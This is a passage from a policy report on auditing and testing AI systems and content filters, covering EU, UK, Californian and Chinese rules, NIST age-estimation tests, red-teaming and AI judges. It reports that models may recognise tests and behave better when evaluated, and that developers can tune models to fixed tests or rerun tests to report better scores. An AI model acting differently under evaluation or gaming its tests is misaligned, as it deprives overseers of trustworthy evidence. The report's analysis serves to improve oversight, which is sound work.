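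Article 37 has stricter rules for auditors than New York does. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor must have proven expertise in risk management and the necessary technical skills. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

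The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, it must also recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the article in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform must then adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it has not. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the act, so a bad audit could be expensive.

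Large accounting firms did much of the work in the first round, in 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY's audit reports on Pinterest, Google Search and other services. These platforms chose well-known firms, so they may have wanted more than the lowest fee, but well-known firms can also be lenient.

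The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 gives more detail on how to do the audits. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. They must consider how likely it is that the platform has broken a rule, that its own controls have missed the breach and that their tests will miss it too. They choose their sample sizes but must justify them. An auditor who checks 60 complaints about illegal posts and finds that the platform handled all of them properly can show only that it mishandles fewer than about 5%.

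Counts of positive and negative opinions are a poor measure of how strict the auditors were. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion on one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breached one duty gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breached thirty. Conclusions on individual duties are more informative, but two auditors can interpret the same duty differently.

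For example, a platform must offer users at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling them. One auditor might confirm that the setting exists and read the company's description of how it works. Another might create test accounts with different viewing histories, turn the setting on and see whether the accounts still got different videos. Both could report a positive conclusion, though the second would have much better evidence.

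### Prices, switching and the cheapest option

If companies were choosing the cheapest auditor, prices would probably be low or falling, and clients would leave strict auditors for lenient ones. The three studies of New York's audits give no prices, so they cannot show whether poor audits cost less than good ones or whether employers that bought more than the legal minimum paid extra.

Gerchick and colleagues provide a little evidence on how often organisations switch auditors. For 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023, they also found a 2024 report from the same organisation on the same tool. The auditor was the same in 11 of these pairs, and in one pair neither report named the auditor. In the remaining pair, Covey, a recruiting software company, had switched from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics.

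Only one switch between auditors is known, which suggests that companies were not changing auditors every year in search of a better deal. But they may have chosen a lenient auditor at the start and had no reason to leave. Staying is also easier because the auditor already knows the tool and the data. Comparing how often strict and lenient auditors lost clients would be a useful test, but it is impossible with a single switch.

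The 12 reports from 2023 without a successor may matter more. Some of the organisations that published them may have stopped using the tool, moved the new report or let the audit lapse. If unhappy clients stopped publishing audits instead of changing auditors, the reports with successors would overstate how loyal clients were. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a central public register, which would make it easier to see who had stopped publishing audits and who had changed auditors.

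The evidence that employers avoided the audit requirement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they sought out the cheapest auditor. In New York, an employer could escape the duty by changing how much weight it gave a score, and it faced little risk if it ignored the law. The random test data shows that at least one auditor would supply an almost meaningless audit, but many employers did not need to buy an audit at all.

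The Illinois audit requirement, which is not yet in force, should be a better test of the race-to-the-cheapest hypothesis than New York's law. Illinois uses thresholds for revenue and computing power, which are much harder to avoid than New York's criterion of how much weight a score carries.

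## Content classifiers and detection tools required by law

Content classifiers should be the easiest checks to regulate, because anyone with a set of correctly labelled messages can run a filter on them and count its mistakes. California, the UK and China all have rules on filters, detection tools or age checks. Of the four sets of rules compared here, only China's includes numerical limits on errors, and those limits apply to the chatbot rather than the filter.

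### Two kinds of error and a misleading average

A classifier can flag a harmless message (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose a platform carries a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 900 harmful messages, misses 100 and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged messages are harmless.

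As with the chatbot filter described earlier, a company that changes the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Filter | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of all messages classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 900 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 98.99% |
| Higher threshold | 600 of 1,000 | 999 | 99.86% |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% |

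The filter that does nothing has the highest accuracy, the measure shown in the last column. A law that required "99% accuracy" would allow that filter and ban the one that catches the most harm.

The share of flagged messages that are harmful also depends on the mix of messages in the test. If a vendor tests the first filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the filter will flag 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of flagged messages were harmful, although the figure on the platform would be 8%.

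A useful legal standard would therefore have to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate, and require the filter to meet both at the threshold the company actually uses. It would also have to specify the test messages, including their number and languages. By the rule of thumb given earlier for chatbots, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%.

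### California's detection tool

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each company must offer a free tool that lets people check whether its own system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. The requirement does not cover text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it by seven months.

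The act describes the tool's features in some detail. For instance, users must be able to upload a file or provide a link, and the tool must show any information it finds about the file's origin. But the act doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate.

The company must put a hidden mark in its content that the detection tool can read, so it would break the law if the tool never detected anything. Reading this mark is much easier than recognising AI content in general. The mark must be permanent or very hard to remove, but only as far as is technically feasible. Under the act, it is unclear whether a tool that recognised 95% of original files and 30% of screenshots would be good enough.

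Someone who does not know which system made a picture must also try each company's tool. If ten tools each had a false positive rate of 1% and erred independently, at least one would wrongly flag a genuine photograph about 10% of the time. TechInformed reported that lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the act's requirements.

### The UK's "minimum standards of accuracy"

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform or search engine to use "accredited technology" to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. To be accredited, a product must meet minimum standards of accuracy that a government minister has approved. Ofcom advised on the standards in May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

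Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) would have developers answer questions about their product and submit evidence, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. An assessor would give each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or 0 points. The product would need at least 80 out of 100 on performance metrics, at least 40 on every other objective, and at least 60 both overall and on each of four broader principles, such as fairness.

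Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) lists five example questions on performance metrics. If Ofcom used only those five, a developer could pass that part with full marks on four and zero on the fifth. Full marks are not easy to get, though. To get them on the first question, a developer must report the false positive rate and have independently verified results from large and varied tests.

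Developers earn points for good evidence about accuracy rather than for accuracy itself. A developer who proves that its filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages could earn as many points as one who proves a rate of 0.1%. On the platform with a million messages, the first filter would raise 49,950 false alarms and the second 999. The results must also show that the product can detect the content and suits its intended use, so an assessor could reject a very poor filter, but would have no numerical threshold to justify the decision.

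The National Crime Agency, which investigates child abuse, wanted tests with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless content. Videntifier, which makes detection software, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses* (2026) that even if it chose the data, it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly. That is a good reason not to rely on developers' own tests, but it doesn't apply to tests that Ofcom or its contractor runs. Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now on legal, technical and cost grounds, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

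Ofcom's better argument for not setting a single numerical threshold is that it does not know, when it accredits a product, which platform will use it. A false positive rate that suits a small forum may be too high for a service with billions of private messages. Ofcom plans to consider the rate again, and may commission independent testing, before it orders a particular platform to use a product, so it could decide case by case what rate is acceptable. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such tools.

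### China's numerical thresholds

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory, but it supports the official registration of chatbots, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Some, such as invasion of privacy and discrimination, would appear on most countries' lists, but listing others, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, serves political censorship.

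The body of the standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of these risks. A reference appendix describes how to test this and adds limits on how often the model refuses to answer:

| Type of question | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that cover all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% of replies free of the risks |
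| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last two rows come close to setting the two limits a filter needs, one on how much it misses and one on how much it wrongly blocks. A chatbot that refused every question would easily pass the second test but fail the third. The third test uses questions the chatbot should answer, on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, where a cautious company would be most likely to block too much.

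The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes harmful replies, so a filter could make the service much safer than the model. The appendix requires classifiers to cover all 31 risks but gives no minimum accuracy figure.

A poor classifier can also distort the test, because software marks some of the replies. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful replies to 1,000 questions, and the software spots only 100 of them. The measured pass rate will be 90%, when the true rate is 80%. To guard against this, the standard also requires the model to reach 90% when people mark the replies.

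### "Highly effective" age checks

The Online Safety Act has a separate test for age checks. Services that allow pornography, among others, must use checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. In its January 2025 guidance, Ofcom divides this into technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, but gives no error rate for any of them. Ofcom accepts several methods, including checks against photo ID and software that estimates age from a face.

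According to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, companies have since introduced these checks widely, and the next step is to evaluate their accuracy. Errors will soon affect more people, because the UK technology secretary announced a ban on social media for children in Kendall (2026), *June progress statement*, and platforms cannot enforce it without checking ages.

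| Rule | What the company or developer must show | Numerical limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | A free tool with listed features that detects the company's own content | None |
| UK accredited technology (Ofcom's draft) | Good evidence of how accurate the product is | None; the pass marks apply to the evidence |
| UK age checks | That the check is "highly effective" on four criteria | None |
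| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Test results for the chatbot | 90% safe replies; 95% and 5% limits on refusals |

Age checks can be given numerical error limits. CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition software, reports in *Meta Age Verification* (2026) that Meta's checks may classify as adults no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The looser limit for older teenagers is sensible because they are harder to tell from adults. But a cap on this error alone would not limit how many adults a company could turn away.

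### The spread between products in NIST's tests

Age estimation also has the best public comparison of competing products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests the software for free for developers anywhere in the world, who can submit a new version at most once every four months. NIST runs the software on photographs it withholds from the developers (Hanaoka 2025, *FATE*) and publishes the results.

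Some of the tests copy Challenge 25, a rule shops use for alcohol, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 must show ID. The wide margin is necessary because the software's estimates are often off by several years. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years in NIST's tests. With a threshold of 18, many 16- and 17-year-olds would pass as adults. Raising it to 25 lets far fewer through, but most people aged 18 to 24 must then prove their age in another way.

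NIST tested six products for its first results in this series, published in 2024. On photographs from immigration applications, the share of minors who passed as 25 or older ranged from 4.7% for Incode to 35.3% for Neurotechnology, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. Either product would satisfy a rule that required only "age estimation software."

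Products have improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 1.7%, achieved by Dermalog. Dermalog's 2024 entry had wrongly passed 33% of minors in photographs from border crossings, the worst result on that set. The two figures may come from different sets of photographs, so they do not measure Dermalog's progress exactly. But they show that a ranking can go out of date within two years, and a law that named approved products would go out of date just as quickly.

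No product ranks first on every measure. In the May results, Entrust's software had the lowest rate so far of wrongly judging women to be too young (6.0%), but only the second lowest for men (12.8%). Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with users' ages and backgrounds, image resolution and the threshold. A company could therefore truthfully cite a first place in NIST's tables for a product that was poorly suited to its own users.

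Accuracy in the 2024 results also depended on the type of photograph. The best false positive rate was 4.7% on application photographs but 13.0% on photographs from border crossings, where a different company, Unissey, did best. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card for one product, explains that an immigration officer takes the border photographs with a webcam, and that they often have poor lighting and turned heads. Officials took the pictures in all four of NIST's main sets. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom by a teenager who wants to look older may be harder to judge than any of them.

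### Filters and detectors on unfamiliar data

Other classifiers can lose far more accuracy on unfamiliar material. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, published in November 2025, Richard Young tested ten filters that screen what people ask chatbots. He ran 1,445 prompts through filters from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public test sets and only 33.8% of new ones. For one of IBM's Granite Guardian filters, the gap was 6.5 percentage points.

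The larger gap most likely arose because the filter had been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. The new prompts may also have been harder, but that would not explain why one filter lost so much more accuracy than another. A buyer who looked only at public test scores could easily have chosen the filter that failed most often on new attacks. Young's main figures measure accuracy, so they combine missed attacks with false alarms.

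Detectors of AI-generated media have a similar weakness. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a 2025 benchmark by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues, contains fake and genuine videos, audio recordings and images that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine items, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. New image and video generators have appeared since 2024, so this benchmark is now dated too.

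These comparisons do not record prices or which products companies bought, so they cannot show that a legal duty leads companies to buy the cheapest filter. They show how much worse one company's filter could be than a rival's while both satisfied a law that sets no minimum standard.

### Tuning to the test

A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to prepare for the test instead of improving the product. In China, a small industry of agencies already helps AI companies pass the 2,000-question test, much as tutors prepare students for an exam, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Some of this coaching may make chatbots safer by the standard's own definition, since a model that learns to refuse one dangerous request may also refuse similar ones. The coaching is a problem when the model learns only the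 examples.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese safeguards are uneven. In Woo (2025), *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, researchers outside China describe Chinese chatbots as often safer than American ones on violence, pornography and self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Woo that recent tests had found them easier to trick into giving dangerous information when users wrote in English. Companies may be tuning their chatbots to the required test, or they may put more work into the language most of their users speak.

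China's standard requires companies to update their question banks at least once a month to keep the test current. This helps less if the company writes the questions itself. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. That is a reasonable way to build a safer chatbot, but if the same questions were then used for the test, the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

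NIST's method is a better defence, because a developer who never sees the photographs cannot train on them. But developers learn their scores, and with up to three submissions a year they could gradually adjust their software to suit NIST's collection. An examiner can look for this by regularly adding new material and comparing scores on old and new items. A large gap, like the one Young found, would suggest that the product had been tuned to the test.

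To catch over-blocking, the examiner must also include harmless messages in the hidden test. Otherwise, a filter that blocked everything would get full marks. The harmless messages should include the ones a filter is most likely to block by mistake, such as a news report about terrorism or a parent's photograph of a child in the bath.

Hidden tests also require someone to hold the data. In December 2024, when Ofcom was still considering independent tests, it looked at how to keep the data away from developers and update it over time. For child abuse images, this is partly a legal problem, because possessing them is normally a crime. The National Crime Agency asked who could lawfully supply and store a test set. Police forces already hold such images for their investigations, so one option would be for them to run the software and give Ofcom only the scores.

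## How much evaluations and red-teaming vary in quality

Evaluations, red-team exercises and audits of a whole AI system leave the tester many more choices than a test of a content classifier does, and each choice can change the result. The evidence suggests that competent testers often reach different answers, at least until they compare their work in detail. If they usually agreed, a weak check would stand out and a company would gain little by looking for one. This does not prove that companies exploit the differences, but a race to the cheapest check could not happen without them.

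### Three government teams test one model

In late 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore each ran the same benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a set way of scoring the answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results.

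On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the United States. All three teams had shown it eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. They then shared their code, read one another's records and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how long a reply they allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

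A second gap came from differences in method rather than a mistake. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States.

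When a model is tested for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, the company wants a low score. A tester who puts little effort into drawing out the model's abilities will tend to produce one and will also cost less, so the cheapest evaluation may often be the most lenient.

The three institutes had no commercial stake in the model, and their experts met every week. Rival testing firms would have less reason to show one another their code, so an error like Singapore's could easily go unnoticed in a commercial report.

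### The choice of test

In a later exercise, in July 2025, British, EU and Australian testers gave hacking tasks to two AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else the testers varied. Both agents did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, than on the 79 tasks of Intercode. A developer that wanted its model to look like a poor hacker could choose Cybench and still comply with a law that required only "a cybersecurity evaluation".

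Results also depend on whether a test involves conversation or action. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that agents' highest safety pass rates on any type of risk were about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier conversational exercise. The two exercises used different models and questions, so the format may explain only part of the gap. Safeguards that passed weak tests have failed stronger ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings can often fail in complex ones.

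Many published benchmarks also have doubtful foundations. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, drawn from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers looked for evidence that each benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. They found a weakness in almost every one:

- About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.
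- About 53% gave evidence that the test was a valid measure.
- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

At least 27% of the evaluations relied partly on whatever questions were easy to get, which can make their results misleading in ways that are hard to see. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that passes it may still fail on larger numbers.

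Most of these benchmarks were research projects not designed for legal compliance, so the percentages may not apply to the tests that companies buy. Judging the quality of a test is also partly a matter of opinion, and the reviewers disagreed fairly often. When two of them examined the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Effort, computing budget and sample size

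Testers usually limit an agent's computing power by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Seah and colleagues used their records to estimate how the agents would have done with lower token limits. With about 125,000 tokens per attempt, the better agent succeeded in just over half of its attempts at Intercode tasks. The success rate rose with higher limits, then levelled off before 1 million tokens. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing.

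A tester could therefore make these agents look less capable by setting a tight budget, but could also find a reasonable budget by checking when a larger one stops improving results. More capable agents may keep benefiting from larger budgets. The testers expected removing one tool or rewording the agent's instructions to matter more, but neither had a significant effect.

Faults in the test can also hide an ability. When the testers searched the records of failed Intercode attempts, they found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one agent's failures and 13% of the other's. One task gave the agents the wrong file name, which caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. The agents could have worked around many of these problems, so the faults did not cause all of those failures, but a tester who never read the records would have blamed the agents for all of them.

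The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one agent succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. For a dangerous task, one success may be enough to cause harm. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, a tester who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing no success, while a tester who tries ten times has an 11% chance.

Sample size can even decide the result when two testers observe the same failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails a legal test only if the tester shows, with 95% confidence, that more than 5% of its conversations contain harmful replies. Two testers both find harmful replies in 8% of conversations:

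| Conversations tested | Conversations with harmful replies | Chance of a result at least this bad if the true rate were 5% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 24% | Pass |
| 1,000 | 80 | Less than 0.01% | Fail |

The smaller test cannot rule out bad luck, so the chatbot passes, and the company pays less for a better result. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by requiring the company to show, with the same confidence, that the rate of harmful replies is below 5%. A small test would then make it harder to pass, and even a chatbot that never gave a harmful reply would need at least 59 conversations.

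Repeating a whole test can also change its score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examines a tool for comparing the safety of models. For models with their safeguards intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the score based on ten runs by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though it was bound to be small because those nine runs were among the ten. A company that disliked its first score could engage in ratings shopping with a single tester by running the test again and reporting the better result.

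### Scoring by people and by AI judges

Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. Reading thousands of them is slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 exercise in which government institutes tested two models in ten languages and had people check the AI judge's decisions. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

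The most common reason was that a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One model, asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to endorse and enable the test. A company that relied on the judge alone would have overstated how often its model was safe in cases like this.

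Some AI judges are much better than others. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build web applications, human reviewers agreed with each other about 89% to 94% of the time. The best AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched their judgments 86% of the time, and the worst, GPT-5.2, only 36%. A good AI judge can come close to a human reviewer, but a rule that merely allowed "automated scoring" would also permit the worst one.

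A judge's consistency is a poor guide to its quality. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with a benchmark's own scoring on 2,160 attempts by AI agents. The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it assessed an attempt twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56% of attempts.

An AI judge's high overall score can be misleading when failures are rare. In an example from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), an AI judge misses every unsafe medical note and still agrees with the doctors 90% of the time. The article also describes a study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Testers would therefore still disagree to some extent even if they all used human experts.

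A judge may also favour models from its own maker. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the choice of judge changed how safe medical answers appeared. OpenAI's judge seemed to rate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 10 percentage points more favourably than its general leniency would explain, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Rules on independence mostly cover people and firms, and few would stop a tester from using the developer's own model as the judge.

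### Access, and models that recognise a test

Testers can examine only what the developer lets them see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects, five of which measured what AI models could do. None of those five documented access to a model before its release or to the internal workings of a commercial model. Their findings came too late to affect the decision to release. The paper also cites research concluding that sending a model messages and reading its replies is not enough for many rigorous audits. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester can count rude replies from outside, but may need to see inside the model to learn why it gave them.

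A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". If a model behaves better in obvious tests, a tester who builds realistic scenarios will spend more and report worse results. Agreement between testers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two teams using obvious tests could reach the same wrong answer.

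### What "red-teaming" has meant

Red-teaming leaves testers even more freedom than a benchmark does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises from the early years of chatbots, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some companies hired specialists in subjects such as national security. Others used members of the public or had language models attack other language models.

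The time they spent varied just as widely. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. With so little time, some kept repeating the kind of attack that worked most easily and did not try harder ones. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. All six found problems, but no company decided against releasing its model.

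Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red-teaming. Some researchers assumed that an attacker could only type messages, while others assumed the attacker could tamper with the model's training. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data.

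They concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They were criticising the claims companies and governments made for red-teaming more than its usefulness, since every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The six cases are old by the standards of AI, and the companies may have done more than they disclosed. Still, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), drawing on earlier research, repeated that the field had no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. A company that can choose its own kind of red-teaming could therefore pick anything from a 30-minute session with a volunteer to six months of work by specialists.

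### Who audits AI systems, and against what

Audits should be more uniform, because an auditor compares a company's work with stated criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) looks for this uniformity in one type of audit, which examines how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Such an audit might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, or how doctors use the model's advice.

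One review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that were relevant. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not describe the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and most lacked an independent outside auditor. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents covered 33 qualities, from fairness to technical performance, using more than 28 approaches. In aerospace, by contrast, outside auditors need specific training and work to a set standard.

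The review's search took place in November 2024. About two-thirds of the documents in the review proposed an audit method instead of applying one, so the review is better evidence of researchers' ideas than of the audits companies buy. Internal staff may sometimes do better work than outsiders because they have access and knowledge that outsiders lack. One hospital study recommended that a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. An outside auditor without the case files could not do that.

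### Signs that quality is improving

The government exercises have produced practical advice. Seah and colleagues suggest trying different settings on a few tasks before the main test, setting the computing budget above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be completed. Vij and colleagues recommend repeated runs, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and automatic flagging of borderline replies. A regulator could require much of this.

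These exercises did more to improve methods than to show how often independent testers agree. In the 2025 agent tests, the teams divided the work instead of repeating one another's tests blind. The American and British institutes had earlier run "separate but complementary tests" on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

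Adan and colleagues add that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. They found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three published exercises, and no published exercise after the one in July 2025. Shared tools make scores easier to compare, but they can spread an error to every team. In the agent tests, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

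Better reporting would let outsiders see more of these differences. A company could report a higher benchmark score for a new release because it improved the instructions or allowed more attempts, even if the model was no better. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that companies, leaderboards and researchers report results so inconsistently that readers cannot reliably compare them. It proposes a common record of how each test was run and applies it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format and a public collection of results. These proposals would make changes of method harder to hide, though they would not improve a bad test.

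In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a standard set of interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template for audits. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. The early results were positive, but the researchers say the method needs more validation. Having two teams separately assess the same system would be a useful next step.

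### What a rule could specify now

Some parts of a good check are ready for a legal standard, while others still depend on the tester's judgement:

| Part of the check | What a rule could require now | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | A written definition of what the test measures and leaves out | Whether the result predicts harm in real use |
| Effort and computing | A budget above the point where gains stop, with records of prompts and tools | Whether a more skilled tester would have found more |
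| Number of trials | A minimum number, a margin of error and the results of every run | How much testing is enough for a very rare disaster |
| Scoring | A comparison of any AI judge with human reviewers, using plenty of unsafe examples | Cases where experts disagree about what is harmful |
| Access | A statement of which version the tester examined and what the developer withheld | How much access to the model's internal workings is enough |
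| Recognition of tests | Disclosure of any sign that the model knew it was in a test | How the model would behave if it did not know |

The requirements in the middle column would rule out some of the easiest ways to get a good result, such as using tiny samples and lenient judges. They would also make vague duties more specific, including the EU's requirement to use "state of the art" methods.

Red-teaming is the hardest to standardise because detailed instructions can make it worse. Feffer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which specific instructions steer testers towards problems somebody has already anticipated, while vague ones can produce findings that have little to do with how people use the system. A rule could set the testers' hours, access and mix of expertise, but it could not require them to think of an attack that nobody has tried.

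## Grading schemes and benchmarked certification

A pass-or-fail check gives the same result to a chatbot that barely meets the standard and to one that fails a tenth as often. A grade shows the difference, so a company may gain from doing better than the minimum. AI assessors have proposed or introduced grades for AI systems and for the depth of a check, and a regulator could also grade the checkers. A high grade for one is weak evidence that the others deserve one. For example, a skilled auditor could spend years inside a company and confidently conclude that its model is dangerous.

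| What gets the grade | Example | What a high grade means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | "Very Good" in the AILuminate benchmark | The chatbot gave few harmful replies in one test | Whether the test covered the dangers that matter |
| The depth of the check | AI Assurance Level 3 | Auditors had access to nearly everything for several years | Whether the company is safe |
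| The checker | 18 of 20 planted defects found | The checker can find faults of that kind | How hard it works for a paying client |

### What a grade rewards

Suppose a law allows harmful replies in at most 2% of test conversations, and a company's chatbot gives them in 5%. The law gives the company a reason to get down to 2%, but not to go further. If a grading scheme adds higher grades at 1% and 0.5%, and hospitals pay more for each, further improvement may be worth the cost. But a company at 1.9% still gains nothing by reaching 1.5%, because its grade stays the same.

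The extra reward for a higher grade comes from customers, insurers or regulators who act on the grade. If none of them do, grading works like a pass-fail test set at the lowest level the law accepts.

Grades for checkers could even make matters worse. In the earlier worked example, a developer saved $1.06 million by hiring a lax checker instead of a strict one. If a public register listed the strict checker as an A and the lax one as a C, and the law accepted both, the developer could use the register to find the lax one. A law could prevent this by allowing only A-graded checkers to examine the most powerful models.

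### Restaurant hygiene cards and crash ratings

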